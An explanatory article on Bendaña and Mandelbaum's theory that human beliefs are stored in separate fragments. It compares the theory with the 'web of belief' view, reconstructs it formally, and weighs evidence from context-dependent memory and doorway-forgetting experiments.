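# Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory of belief fragments as data structures

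## What is a theory of how beliefs are stored?

Fragmentation theories of belief, found in philosophy and cognitive science, hold that a person's beliefs are divided into separate sets, called fragments, rather than forming a single body of information. A person can use one fragment while another is inactive. In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), the philosophers Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum proposed an unusually literal version, in which the human mind contains many data structures full of beliefs and searches and revises each one largely independently of the others. They were arguing against an older view, the "web of belief", in which everything a person believes is connected in one network.

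A familiar kind of case makes such theories attractive. A woman reads in an email that the bridge on her way to work will close the next day. She understands the message and has no reason to doubt it. In the morning she drives to the bridge as usual, and remembers the email only when she sees the bridge. Nobody had to tell her again, so the information was in her head all along, but it played no part in her choice of route.

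We can ask three questions about her. What is it to believe that a bridge is closed? Did she believe it while she was driving towards the bridge? And how was her mind storing the information, if seeing the bridge brought it back and starting the car did not? These questions are separate. A philosopher could settle what belief is without knowing how memory works, and a psychologist could describe memory in detail without deciding whether the driver "really believed" anything about the bridge at a quarter past eight. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory answers the third question, about how information is stored and retrieved, but it relies on a particular view of what belief is, so that view has to come first.

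### What a belief is

Representationalists hold that believing something means having a mental representation of it that is stored and plays the right role. A representation is an inner symbol or marker that stands for a state of affairs, as a sentence or a map does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then doesn't think about snails for several days. A video about molluscs reminds Kai of the fact, and Kai mentions it to their daughter. For a representationalist, a representation with the content "garden snails are hermaphrodites" stayed in Kai's mind throughout those days and helped cause the remark.

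The words "playing the right role" matter because Kai could have hoped or doubted the same thing about snails. The representation is a belief because of what it does. Bendaña and Mandelbaum require only that a belief be the kind of thing that can be true or false, that perception can cause, and that can enter into inferences. They tell readers who want to keep the word "belief" for something that meets a stricter standard to read "information" instead.

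In several works, Mandelbaum favours psychofunctionalism, the view that belief is whatever state plays the causal role that empirical psychology discovers for it, rather than the role common sense gives it. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, write that belief "is characterized by its actual causal role in cognition", by which they mean how it interacts with perception and other mental processes and how it affects behaviour. They compare this with discovering what gold is. People could identify gold fairly well long before anyone knew its atomic structure, but knowing that structure gave them a way to tell it from pyrite. Psychologists might likewise find a state that does most of what people ordinarily expect of beliefs, and then correct some of those expectations. They might also find nothing close enough. Porot and Mandelbaum accept that, in that case, belief does not exist, just as there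 is no phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off.

A psychofunctionalist therefore need not worry much about results that sound odd in everyday speech. If the states that turn out to play the role of belief sometimes contradict each other within one person, then people have contradictory beliefs, and ordinary reluctance to say so is little reason to deny it.

Dispositionalists hold instead that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will tend to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to be surprised if the fridge is empty, and to conclude readily that there is beer in the house. Anyone with these dispositions has the belief, however their mind works inside.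 Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who act and react exactly as believers do, but whose inner workings are unknown to us. He thinks it would be perverse to refuse to call them believers until we had looked inside. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens belief on this view to a personality trait, since no single item in the head has to make a person extraverted. Traits also come in degrees. The driver has some of the dispositions of someone who believes that the bridge is closed (she would have said so if a colleague had asked) but lacks others, and for a dispositionalist there may be nothing more to report about whether she believes it.

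Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) think there is more to report. One of their arguments uses an old card-sorting experiment in which some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs, and others a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, which are the same cards. The people given the negative instruction were slower and made more mistakes, presumably because they had taken in the instruction in a form with extra negations to work through. A dispositionalist can say that these people had a disposition to sort slowly, but must still explain where that disposition came from. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the driver had stored the representation but failed to access it. Her case looks unclear because the story leaves out what kind of failure it was.

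Schwitzgebel replies that the picture of stored sentences is a cartoon sketch of something far messier, which he compares to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems. The problem appears when one tries to count beliefs. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2025) describes Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are fewer than 100 bottles of it, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. If such beliefs vary along nine dimensions (brand, price, location and the like) with ten values each, she has a billion (10⁹) of them. If she stored even one in a hundred separately, she would have ten million representations about a few bottles of beer. Representationalists answer that most of these beliefs are tacit, meaning that Cynthia stores a handful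 and can quickly derive the rest.

Schwitzgebel knows of no evidence for a sharp line between beliefs that are stored and beliefs that can be derived from them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had suggested a test. They reasoned that inferring takes longer than looking up, so a person who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate that delay from the time it takes to process the sentence and the effects of everything else that makes a question easy or hard.

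This is a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum wherever their explanations depend on how many copies of a belief a person has. It seems to be less of a problem for the idea of separate stores. Cynthia's billion beliefs could all be derivable from one store and none of them from another, and that would matter a good deal to what she does next, even if nobody could list the contents of either. Schwitzgebel also allows that a dispositionalist may accept a representational architecture underneath the dispositions, while denying that the architecture is what makes someone a believer. In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2016) went further and promised to abandon dispositionalism once cognitive scientists could point to the structure a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school. So evidence about storage can interest both dispositionalists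 and representationalists, though they will describe it differently.

### One list or three folders

A data structure is an arrangement of information that makes some ways of finding, adding and changing it easy and others hard. Somebody might know ten facts. Four concern the office: it closes at six, the printer is on the second floor, Maria runs the payroll, and Maria's phone number ends in 44. Three concern the swimming pool: it opens at seven, the lockers take a one-euro coin, and Maria swims there on Tuesdays. Three concern a sister's flat: the door code, the bin day and the cat's name. If all ten are on one sheet of paper, one per line, this person can answer any question about them by reading at most ten lines. A search for "Maria" turns up three facts. When Maria changes her number, only one line has to be corrected.

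Now suppose the owner sorts the same facts into three folders labelled "office", "pool" and "flat", and puts a second copy of Maria's number in the pool folder, where it is also useful. Finding the cat's name means reading at most three labels and three lines, and the folders save more reading as the number of facts grows. But an owner who opens only the pool folder while at the pool finds two facts about Maria and misses the one about payroll. If Maria hands out her new number at the pool, the owner corrects the copy there, but the office folder still has the old one. The collection now contains a contradiction, which can cause no trouble for years as long as nobody opens both folders at once.

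The driver's mistake seems natural if beliefs are stored in separate folders. She stored the closure in one folder, opened another for her morning drive, and opened the right one only when she saw the bridge. This is only a sketch, and a single list, read carelessly, would produce the same mistake.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum distinguish stores of beliefs partly by patterns of access. They see no important difference between two databases that a person can open only one at a time and one database of which the person can reach only half. A fragment is therefore a stored set of beliefs that a person can access and revise independently of other such sets, and the image of folders illustrates that independence. In a footnote, they admit that they have "absolutely no idea" how to work out what evidence could show whether a given failure comes from poor organisation or from a poor search. This is awkward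 for them because, in many of the experiments they rely on, people fail to find something.

A theory of how beliefs are stored is a theory about cognitive architecture, which includes the arrangement of a mind's stores and the processes that read from them and write to them. Individual beliefs come and go within that architecture. "She forgot about the bridge" describes what happened on one morning. "Her mind only ever consults part of what it has stored" is a claim about architecture, and if it is true, it was also true on the mornings when she got to work without incident. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that their claim concerns processing, however the brain implements it, so a fragment doesn't have to be a patch of brain tissue. A computer can scatter the contents of two folders across the same disk and still open them separately. A brain scan that found every belief drawing on the same regions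 would therefore not refute the theory, and one that found separate regions would not be enough to establish it.

Representationalism alone doesn't determine how beliefs are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say it is compatible with both the simplest memory and the most convoluted. Even the format of the representations affects how beliefs are updated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountain 15 kilometres north of a river. Someone who stores this as a sentence can change the figure to 20 and leave every other sentence as it was. On a map, moving the mountain also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk to the oasis. Maps therefore keep themselves consistent, which is an advantage, but a person with inconsistent beliefs would then seem to need more than one map, and so separate stores.

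### Two ways of reading "fragment"

One can talk about fragments without being a representationalist. In *The Fragmented Mind*, a review of the volume containing Bendaña and Mandelbaum's chapter, Aronowitz (2023) found a deep divide between the contributors who are dispositionalists and those who are representationalists. Suppose a person knows in biology class that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but takes them for a vegetable when they appear on a restaurant menu. For a dispositionalist, saying that this person has two fragments means that two sets of beliefs explain the behaviour better than one. Each fragment is then internally consistent and conflicts with the other by definition, because the theorist divided the beliefs that way. A representationalist takes the fragments to be real parts of the person's mind, so one could investigate whether a given fragment is internally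 consistent, and it might not be.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast their view with those of David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker, Andy Egan, and Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. They describe these philosophers as agnostic about how minds store beliefs, and satisfied to treat fragments as a "modeling convenience".

Aronowitz shows why this matters by asking when a new fragment arises. Suppose a student in a Portuguese class looks at a chart of pastries. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the unfamiliar setting may open a new fragment, and the student stores information about these pastries separately from everything else they know about pastry. This is a mental event with a cause and a particular time, and it can happen even if nothing on the chart contradicts what the student already thinks. For a dispositionalist, there is no second fragment until the student's behaviour starts to become inconsistent,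 and there may be no particular moment when that began.

Egan asks what stops a theorist from adding another belief state for every odd piece of behaviour, until the states merely redescribe what the person did. Aronowitz replies that a representationalist doesn't face this problem, because a person simply has as many fragments as they have. That seems right about the fragments themselves. If they are real, claims about them can be false, and one can deny that there are any, as the philosopher Aaron Norby has. But a psychologist who sees only behaviour can still invent a fragment for each puzzling result. The way to prevent this is to say in advance when the mind opens a new fragment and which fragment it will consult.

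## What do Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim, and what do they deny?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum state their theory, Fragmentation, as five theses and contrast it with a rival, the Web, which also has five. Each theory is the conjunction of its theses, so one false thesis makes the whole theory false. Both theories are therefore easy to refute, and a result that counts against one thesis of the Web may do little to support the other four theses of Fragmentation.

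| Topic | The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | **Unity:** all of a person's beliefs are in one database. | **Isolation:** beliefs are in distinct data structures, and the mind can access each one independently. |
| Revision | **Quineanism:** revision is sensitive to properties of the person's whole set of beliefs. | **Locality:** revision normally takes place within one fragment at a time. |
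| Contradiction | **Consistency:** when one belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it. | **Inconsistency:** P and not-P in the same fragment set off a revision, but P in one fragment and not-P in another need not. |
| Copies | **Uniqueness:** the store has no duplicate beliefs. | **Redundancy:** different fragments may contain separate copies of the same belief. |
| Resistance | **Conservatism:** the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is. | **Multiple Resistance:** the beliefs that most resist revision are those with the most copies. |

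Under Unity, a person's belief that 9 × 3 = 27 and their belief that their parents are immigrants belong to the same network, even if they are only remotely connected. Under Isolation, the two beliefs can be as separate as the contents of the office and pool folders.

Quineanism and Locality differ over what happens when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose a woman learned everything she knows about pop music and dinosaurs from the same friend, then catches the friend lying about a band. Under Quineanism, her revisions are sensitive to all her beliefs at once, so the lie also counts against what she believes about dinosaurs. Under Locality, she will probably correct her beliefs about music and keep repeating what the friend told her about dinosaurs. The word "normally" allows for occasions when two fragments are active together, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum handle with a separate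 process called Merge.

Suppose she reads a notice at the swimming pool saying that the pool will be shut throughout January. Under Consistency, she drops every belief that conflicts with the notice, including her belief, formed at the office, that her colleague Maria will be racing at the pool on 12 January. Under Inconsistency, she can keep that belief in her office fragment, although she would have to drop it if it were in the same fragment as what she learned from the notice. Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat consistency mainly as a matter of the form of beliefs. Someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can believe that Twain was born in Missouri and that Clemens was not. These beliefs can't both be true, but neither has the form of the other with a "not" added, so even the Web allows a person to have both.

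The same reader may believe that Twain was funny and that Clemens was funny. A defender of Uniqueness can accept this, since the two beliefs contain different concepts. Redundancy also allows two copies of the belief that Twain was funny, built from the same concepts, and allows the mind to use or revise each copy independently. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call such copies tokens of one belief. Redundancy doesn't follow from Isolation, because the owner of three folders could keep every fact in exactly one of them. Duplicates don't require separate folders either, since the owner of a single sheet could write Maria's number on it twice.

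In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) add that each fragment is internally consistent and contains no duplicates. A fragment therefore resembles a small web of beliefs, and the dispute is over whether a person has one web or many.

Porot and Mandelbaum also give an example that fits Conservatism. If you believe that your shirt is green and then notice that you are standing under a coloured light, you can decide that it is blue and change almost nothing else you believe. Giving up a truth of arithmetic would require far more changes. According to Multiple Resistance, how hard a belief is to give up depends instead on how many copies of it a person has, so "I am a good person" could be harder to give up than any truth of arithmetic if people have more copies of it.

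These two theses conflict only when combined with the rest of each theory. On their own they are compatible, since removing a belief with fifty copies takes fifty revisions, and a defender of Conservatism could count those too. But on the Web every belief has one copy, so how much we must revise to change it depends on what else follows from it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that revising logic would require more changes than revising one's opinion of oneself, however the changes are counted.

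### The predictions

Bendaña and Mandelbaum derive three predictions from each set of theses. From Consistency, they infer that people who acquire new information resolve any conflicts between it and what they already believe, other things being equal. From Inconsistency, they infer that people are very likely to store contradictions. But Inconsistency only permits contradictions. For contradictions to be likely, people must also pick up conflicting information in different fragments and seldom have both fragments active. That is plausible enough for someone who hears one account of a strike while at work and another while at home.

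The predictions about context differ more. If a person's whole set of beliefs guides her reasoning, moving her to another room shouldn't typically change what she recalls or concludes, unless the room is relevant to the task. Given Isolation and Locality, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect access to information to be "extremely context sensitive", so an experimenter should be able to get independent answers to the same question just by changing something irrelevant.

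Both derivations need assumptions beyond the theses themselves. Quineanism, as worded, is about revising beliefs, while the prediction is about recall and reasoning, and a mind could in principle revise globally but recall selectively. Isolation doesn't specify what activates a fragment. If only the topic did, a question about Portugal would activate the Portugal fragment whichever room the person was in. The prediction therefore depends on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's further proposal that people search for fragments mainly by the setting in which they learned something.

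Conservatism and Consistency together imply that people will be less likely to revise beliefs about logic and mathematics than beliefs about nearly anything else. Someone who gave up *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", might have to make infinitely many other changes to stay consistent. From Multiple Resistance, Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that the beliefs people identify with will be the hardest to change. This prediction requires the extra premise that people have more copies of such beliefs than of any others.

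Bendaña and Mandelbaum qualify the Web's predictions with the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system does when it works as it should, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion, with limited time and attention. A bookkeeper who gets a sum wrong late at night can still add. Similarly, a defender of the Web can say that the mind's competence is to remove every explicit contradiction, and that any left over are performance errors. They are less sure about contradictions that emerge only after a long chain of reasoning, but they assume that the same excuse covers those, and allow it for the other predictions too.

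With this proviso, one stored contradiction doesn't refute the Web, and neither do a hundred if they are scattered as slips usually are. A regular pattern would be harder to excuse. If somebody always gave one answer in the kitchen and the opposite answer in the garden, tiredness would be a poor explanation. The predictions on both sides are also rather loose. Nobody has said how many contradictions people must store for storing them to count as "very likely", or how large an effect of context defenders of the Web could dismiss as noise.

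### A reconstruction in symbols

Bendaña and Mandelbaum do not give a formal model, but one can reconstruct a simple one from their theses. Let a person's store be a set of pairs,

S = {(h₁, B₁), (h₂, B₂), …, (hₙ, Bₙ)},

where each h is a heading and each B is a set of beliefs. A context c, such as being at the office on a Monday, selects some of these pairs as active. Call the selected pairs A(c). The mind then follows three rules:

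- **Reasoning:** in context c, the person draws conclusions only from beliefs in A(c).
- **Revision:** information learned in c enters only the sets in A(c), and pushes beliefs out of only those sets.
- **Consistency:** no single set keeps both P and not-P, but one set may contain P while another contains not-P.

Let P be "Maria's number ends in 44" and Q be "the staff list is correct", and suppose the store has two fragments:

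- (office, {P, if P then Q})
- (pool, {not-P})

At the office, only the first pair is active, so the person concludes Q and calls the number on the staff list. At the pool, only the second pair is active, and the same person tells a friend that Maria's number has changed. Both sets obey the consistency rule.

If the person reasoned from the whole store at once, the premises would include both P and not-P. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the person could conclude that Maria is a cat. Even without that rule, they would have reason both to trust the old number and not to trust it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum write that acting and reasoning both ways at once "borders on incoherence", so they think contradictory beliefs are very hard to fit into the Web.

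Suppose a colleague at the office now announces Maria's new number. Not-P enters the office set, so P has to leave, and the person no longer has a reason to believe Q. The pool set still contains not-P, so there are now two copies of it, as Redundancy allows. If Maria later goes back to her old number and mentions it only at the pool, P replaces not-P there and the sets contradict each other again, this time with P in the pool set and not-P in the office set.

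Separate fragments can also stop a person from drawing a conclusion when their beliefs don't conflict. Porot and Mandelbaum describe someone who has P in one fragment and "if P then Q" in another. This person won't infer Q unless the two are active together, even if *modus ponens* is built into the mind as a law of thought. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add in a footnote that, on almost any fragmented view, people won't always believe the conjunction of two things they believe.

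In this model, the Web's single store is the special case with one pair, active in every context. The model only partly explains Multiple Resistance. If a belief is in k sets and each context activates one set, removing the belief from all of them takes at least k separate occasions. That could explain why a belief comes back after someone seems to have given it up, but not why a person would refuse to give up even one copy.

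### Does anyone hold the Web?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum are "not very concerned" with whether any philosopher has endorsed all five of the Web's theses. They think the theses are implicit in many models of the mind. The American philosopher W. V. Quine is the person most closely associated with the picture, and they admit that how to read him is contentious.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compared the totality of our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to revise some of them, but logic alone doesn't determine which. We could keep any statement by claiming to have hallucinated, or even by amending the laws of logic. In practice, Quine expected us to make small changes. A surprising experience on Elm Street might lead us to re-evaluate the statement that there are brick houses there, along with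 a few related ones, because of "our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible". This is close to Conservatism but fits less well with Quineanism, since the revision is limited to a few related statements.

Quine was also writing about evidence more than about memory. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, explains Quine's holism as a thesis about the logic of testing, using the examples of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and found Neptune. When Mercury did not move as the theory implied, they eventually gave up Newton's law. In both cases, they could tell from the failed prediction that something was wrong, but not what. Quine later called his 1951 statement of the view "needlessly strong" and spoke of "chunks" of science just large enough to imply something observable. He accepted that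 scientists can, in practice, revise widely separate areas independently. Verhaegh thinks Quine changed his emphasis rather than his view, because he still treated science as one whole in principle. On either reading, Quine's holism is compatible with almost any arrangement of beliefs in a person's head.

*The Web of Belief* (1978), the textbook Quine wrote with J. S. Ullian, fits the Web even less well. It contains something like Quineanism, since Quine and Ullian hold that we accept or reject a new belief in light of all our beliefs. But they also observe that people sometimes keep assenting to contradictory sentences, because inconsistency isn't always obvious. They think of a belief as a disposition, and compare giving someone a belief to charging a battery. If a belief is only a disposition, there are no stored copies to count, so Uniqueness is neither true nor false.

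Bendaña and Mandelbaum's other philosophical example is Jerry Fodor, who they say "arguably" thought that revising beliefs, and all other central thinking, required constant access to everything a person has stored. Simplified models in philosophy come closer to the Web. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 2008 paper in which Andy Egan describes how philosophers often represent a person as having a single consistent body of beliefs that guides all of their deliberate actions all the time. Egan adds that real people plainly don't live up to this. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, calls a similar assumption the Unified Picture and finds it in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Someone can use such a model without thinking that human memory works that way.

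Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say that Soar and EPIC, two computer architectures for modelling human cognition, presuppose that any information in memory is available to guide a task, as do many models that treat belief as probability. This was truer of Soar in the past than it is now. According to Laird's *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2008), Soar had a single long-term memory until a few years earlier. It consisted of production rules, which are if–then rules that act when their conditions match the contents of short-term memory. Even then, the situation determined which rules acted. Soar now has a separate memory for facts, and according to its *Semantic Memory* documentation, one command saves a structure as a new entry even if it is already linked to an existing one. Current versions therefore fit neither Unity nor Uniqueness, though Soar separates its memories by kind of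 knowledge, not by where the knowledge was learned.

It is hard, then, to find anyone who has defended all five theses as a description of how people store beliefs, so refuting the Web is less impressive than it sounds. Porot and Mandelbaum state flatly that human belief storage is not a web. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are more careful, writing that they have not established that the Web is false or that Fragmentation is true. They suspect that the truth lies somewhere between the two.

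### A view in between

Many positions lie between them, because someone can accept one thesis and reject another. The logician David Makinson, for instance, discussed an author who believes every sentence in their book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. Lai reads Makinson as assuming that the author has a single set of beliefs. If Lai is right, Makinson accepted something like Unity but denied Consistency.

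A fuller intermediate view can start from standard models of memory, in which current cues activate stored items according to their similarity to the cues (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). On such a view, a person might have one store, with exactly one copy of each belief, but reason with and revise only the beliefs that current cues bring to mind. Unity and Uniqueness are true of this person, while Quineanism and Consistency are false. P and not-P can remain in the store for years if no cue brings both to mind. The person's answers will vary with the room whenever the room supplies some of the cues.

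This person would behave much as Fragmentation predicts, except in two ways. There are no fixed groups, so a belief about Maria might come to mind with the payroll on Monday and with the swimming lanes on Tuesday. And because there is only one copy of her number, correcting it once corrects it for every context. Bendaña and Mandelbaum might reply that, by their standard, a single store with restricted access can count as several. That would make Isolation easier to defend, but the store would still lack the extra copies that Redundancy allows and Multiple Resistance needs.

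Bendaña's later dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024), adopts a much weaker definition. It defines fragmentation "minimally" as the view that the best model of how people access information has a structure that permits "selective, variable-mediated access" rather than "always-on, global access". Some variable, such as the setting or the task, affects which information a person can use. A person with one store and one copy of each belief can fully satisfy this definition, because it concerns only access. It leaves open whether there are separate data structures, whether each is consistent, whether beliefs have copies, and which beliefs are hardest to change.

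Bendaña argues that even this minimal view has consequences for what belief is, and that it weakens simple forms of dispositionalism. The view is also far easier to support than the five theses of 2021. If people recall different things in different rooms, that is direct evidence for it. The same result supports Isolation only if a single store with changing cues would not have produced it, and supports Redundancy only if some part of it depends on there being two copies.

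## How is a fragment created and found?

If people reason from only some of their beliefs at a time, something must determine which ones. The formal model lets each context select the active fragments but doesn't explain how. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose five principles to explain this. They call the principles speculative and claim only that intuition and existing data don't obviously rule them out. Their explanation relies mostly on the Environmental Principle and the Headings Principle, the only two for which they cite experiments.

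### Places as headings

According to the Environmental Principle, people open a new fragment when they enter a new environment. Someone who visits Spain for the first time opens a fragment headed "Spain", and others for Madrid airport and the Sagrada Família. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the fragment for Spain to contain less than the fragments for particular Spanish cities, because the more specific place takes precedence. They compare this to how the concept of a bird carries more information than the concept of an animal, even though all birds are animals.

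In their main example, you go into a café called Bar Bert for the first time. You open a fragment whose heading is your concept of the café, and you store in it whatever you learn there, whether or not it has anything to do with cafés. If you come across the word "pusillanimous" at Bar Bert, you may form the beliefs that cowards are pusillanimous and that the word is a needlessly pretentious synonym for "cowardly", and you store both under "Bar Bert". You should then be quicker to recall that cowards are pusillanimous if someone first reminds you of the café.

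Later, as a regular at Bar Bert, you learn that warblers pass through New York in May. This also goes into the Bar Bert fragment. But if you want to see more warblers, it would be useful to store the information elsewhere too, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that you can copy it into a new fragment headed "warbler". You won't do this if you are distracted. Headings therefore start out as places, but any concept that matters enough to the person can become one. Copying is also one way to get the duplicates that Redundancy allows.

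According to the Headings Principle, when something outside a person prompts a search, the mind looks first through the headings, not the contents. Bendaña and Mandelbaum find a similar idea in the headed-records model that John Morton and colleagues published in 1985, in which memory consists of isolated records that a person can reach only through their headings. Someone who needs a fact forms a description of it and compares that description with the headings. If the description doesn't match, they fail to find the fact even though it is in their memory. The owner of the three folders had the same trouble when looking for Maria's payroll job under "pool".

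Bendaña and Mandelbaum also compare fragments with the mental files that Jerry Fodor described in 2008, which have searchable labels too. But a mental file normally collects information about one thing. A file on Maria would contain her job, her phone number and the day she swims. The Bar Bert fragment contains a pretentious word and a fact about bird migration, which belong together only because you learned them in the same café. The warbler fragment is much more like a file. As Murez argues in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, the two notions serve different but complementary purposes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take the label from Fodor, without the rule that everything under it must be about the same thing.

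### The search, step by step

Suppose you are looking at some birds and wonder when warblers pass through New York. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the search to go like this:

1. Search the fragment that is already active, which normally depends on where you are.
2. If the answer isn't there, look for a fragment with the heading "warbler".
3. If there isn't one, look for a heading that matches something else you have noticed, such as a tree, or another part of the question, such as New York. If several fragments have that heading, choose the one that was active most recently.
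4. If you still have no answer, search the largest fragment.

Step 3 applies the Secondary Property Principle, and step 4 applies the Size Principle. The "largest" fragment is the one with the most links between distinct beliefs.

If you ask yourself the question while sitting in Bar Bert, you find the answer at step 1. If you are in a park and have made the copy, you find it at step 2. If you are in the park but never made the copy, you may search a fragment about trees, then your largest fragment, and conclude that you don't know the answer. You would still remember it as soon as somebody mentioned Bar Bert.

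In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, you search the headings of fragments before their contents. For example, you go to Cafe Cat for the first time, and a friend there tells you that Bar Bert has moved to another street. You create a fragment for Cafe Cat and store the news in it. When someone mentions Bar Bert a week later, you open the Bar Bert fragment, which still has the old address. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect you to open that fragment even if the Cafe Cat fragment contains more information about Bar Bert.

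Their principles don't obviously have this result. Your friend also mentioned Bar Bert, and by the Headings Principle that should have opened the Bar Bert fragment immediately. Both fragments would have been active, and you could have corrected the address in the right place. To get the result they describe, Bendaña and Mandelbaum need the new surroundings to outweigh what the friend is talking about, and they give no rule for this.

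Bendaña and Mandelbaum write that if someone asks you for an example of a pretentious synonym, recovering "pusillanimous" will activate everything else in the Bar Bert fragment. But the question doesn't mention a café, so it is unclear how you would recover the word to begin with. The four steps would lead you to it only if you were at Bar Bert or Bar Bert were your largest fragment. Yet people can produce words without remembering where they learned them. Perhaps they routinely copy words into other fragments, or can search contents after all. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that the search goes through headings only "in the first instance", and they leave open whether people have a central, unfragmented store of concepts.

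### Where new information goes

The order for storing information is slightly different from the order for searching. In a familiar place, you would normally use the fragment for that place. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum also imagine that you see warblers somewhere familiar and have no warbler fragment. If there is a tree nearby, you might use a fragment with the heading "tree". If nothing else stands out, the Recency Principle applies, and the information goes into the most recently active fragment. The largest fragment is again the last resort. Recency is a separate step in storing, whereas in searching it only decides between fragments with the same heading.

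This could make some information very hard to find. Suppose you see the warblers just after arguing on the phone about a gas bill, and the sighting is stored in the gas-bill fragment because it was the last one active. A later search for warblers would try your current surroundings, the headings "warbler" and "tree", and the largest fragment, but would never reach the gas-bill fragment. Maybe people do lose information this way, and an experiment could test this, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't discuss the possibility.

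It is also hard to see when the storage process would reach the steps involving trees or gas bills. According to the Environmental Principle, you opened a fragment for the park on your first visit, so you can use that fragment whenever you are there. The later steps matter only if something stops you from using it.

The largest gap in the account is that nobody has said what counts as a new environment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that, other things being equal, people create a fragment for each new room they enter, and that a change in time can have the same effect as a change of place. They don't say how much time must pass, whether Bar Bert becomes a new environment when it has new owners and different furniture, or whether a familiar office becomes one when strangers are using it. It is just as unclear when a description matches a fragment's heading. "That place with the wobbly tables"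 might or might not match "Bar Bert", and there may be degrees of matching. Until these questions are answered, the principles allow a psychologist to invent a fragment for each puzzling result.

### Remembering in the place where you learned

The simplest evidence for the Headings Principle is context-dependent memory, the tendency to remember something better in the situation where one learned it. We should expect this if the situation supplies the heading. (Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain in the same way why an animal's extinguished fear or appetite can return when the animal goes back to where it acquired it.) Zhang (2018) calls context dependence a hallmark of episodic memory (memory for events in one's own life) and finds it consistently across a wide range of studies. One of these studies recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains while they were learning. Strong theta waves, a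 slow rhythm of brain activity, predicted better recognition of an item later if its context was the same, but worse recognition if the experimenters had rearranged the context.

The obvious rival explanation is that people have a single store of beliefs, and what they retrieve from it changes with the cues around them. If people take in features of a room while they learn, returning to the room helps them remember what they learned, just as hearing the first letter of a forgotten name helps them recall it.

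The two explanations differ over recognition. In a recall test, people produce the items themselves, while in a recognition test the experimenter names an item and asks whether it was there. Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin (2011), in *Walking through doorways causes forgetting*, note that effects of context are more reliable in recall than in recognition. This makes sense if the room is one cue among several, because the item's name is such a good cue that the room adds little. It is less clear why this would happen if people search headings first, because the item's name is part of a fragment's contents, so someone in the wrong room should have trouble finding it in either test.

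Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say that the Environmental Principle "just falls out of" work on context-dependent memory. The principle doesn't seem to follow from that work, because a room can help people retrieve what they learned there even if they never created a separate store for it.

### Walking through doorways

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's other evidence for the Headings Principle is that people forget things when they walk into another room. They cite an experiment by Radvansky and Copeland (2006) in which people moved through a virtual building, carrying objects such as a red cube from table to table. At each table, they put down one object and picked up another, which then disappeared from view. The next table was the same distance away whether it was across a large room or through a doorway. On the way, the name of an object sometimes appeared on the screen, and people had to say whether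 it was the one they were carrying or the one they had just put down. They did worse if they had just gone through a doorway, especially when asked about the object they were carrying.

In their 2011 paper, Radvansky and colleagues found the effect again on ordinary computer monitors. When their 55 participants stayed in one room, they failed to recognise 12% of the objects they had handled. After they went through a doorway, they failed to recognise 19%. Another 60 people carried boxes of six blocks through real rooms, and they failed to recognise 23% when they stayed in one room and 28% after a doorway.

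The third experiment in that paper matters most here. Radvansky and colleagues wanted to know whether the doorway effect was simply context-dependent memory. If people forget because they have left the room where they picked up the object, they should remember better when they go back. So 48 people took one of four kinds of route before each question:

| Route | Different rooms | Handled objects not recognised |
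|---|---|---|
| Across one room | 1 | 11% |
| Into a second room | 2 | 14% |
| Into a second room and back to the first | 2 | 16% |
| Into a second room and on to a third | 3 | 20% |

Going back to the original room did not improve people's memory. Their memory depended on how many different rooms they had been in, and Radvansky and colleagues wrote that they could "confidently reject a context-based account" of the effect.

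This is a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who use context-dependent memory and the doorway effect as evidence for the same principle. If that principle is right, returning to a familiar room should reactivate its fragment. They cite the 2011 paper for the assumption that only one event is active in the mind at a time, but don't discuss the people who went back. They could reply that context is unlikely to affect a recognition test given a few seconds later, as Radvansky and colleagues themselves thought about this task. But then the doorway effect needs another explanation and is no longer evidence for headings.

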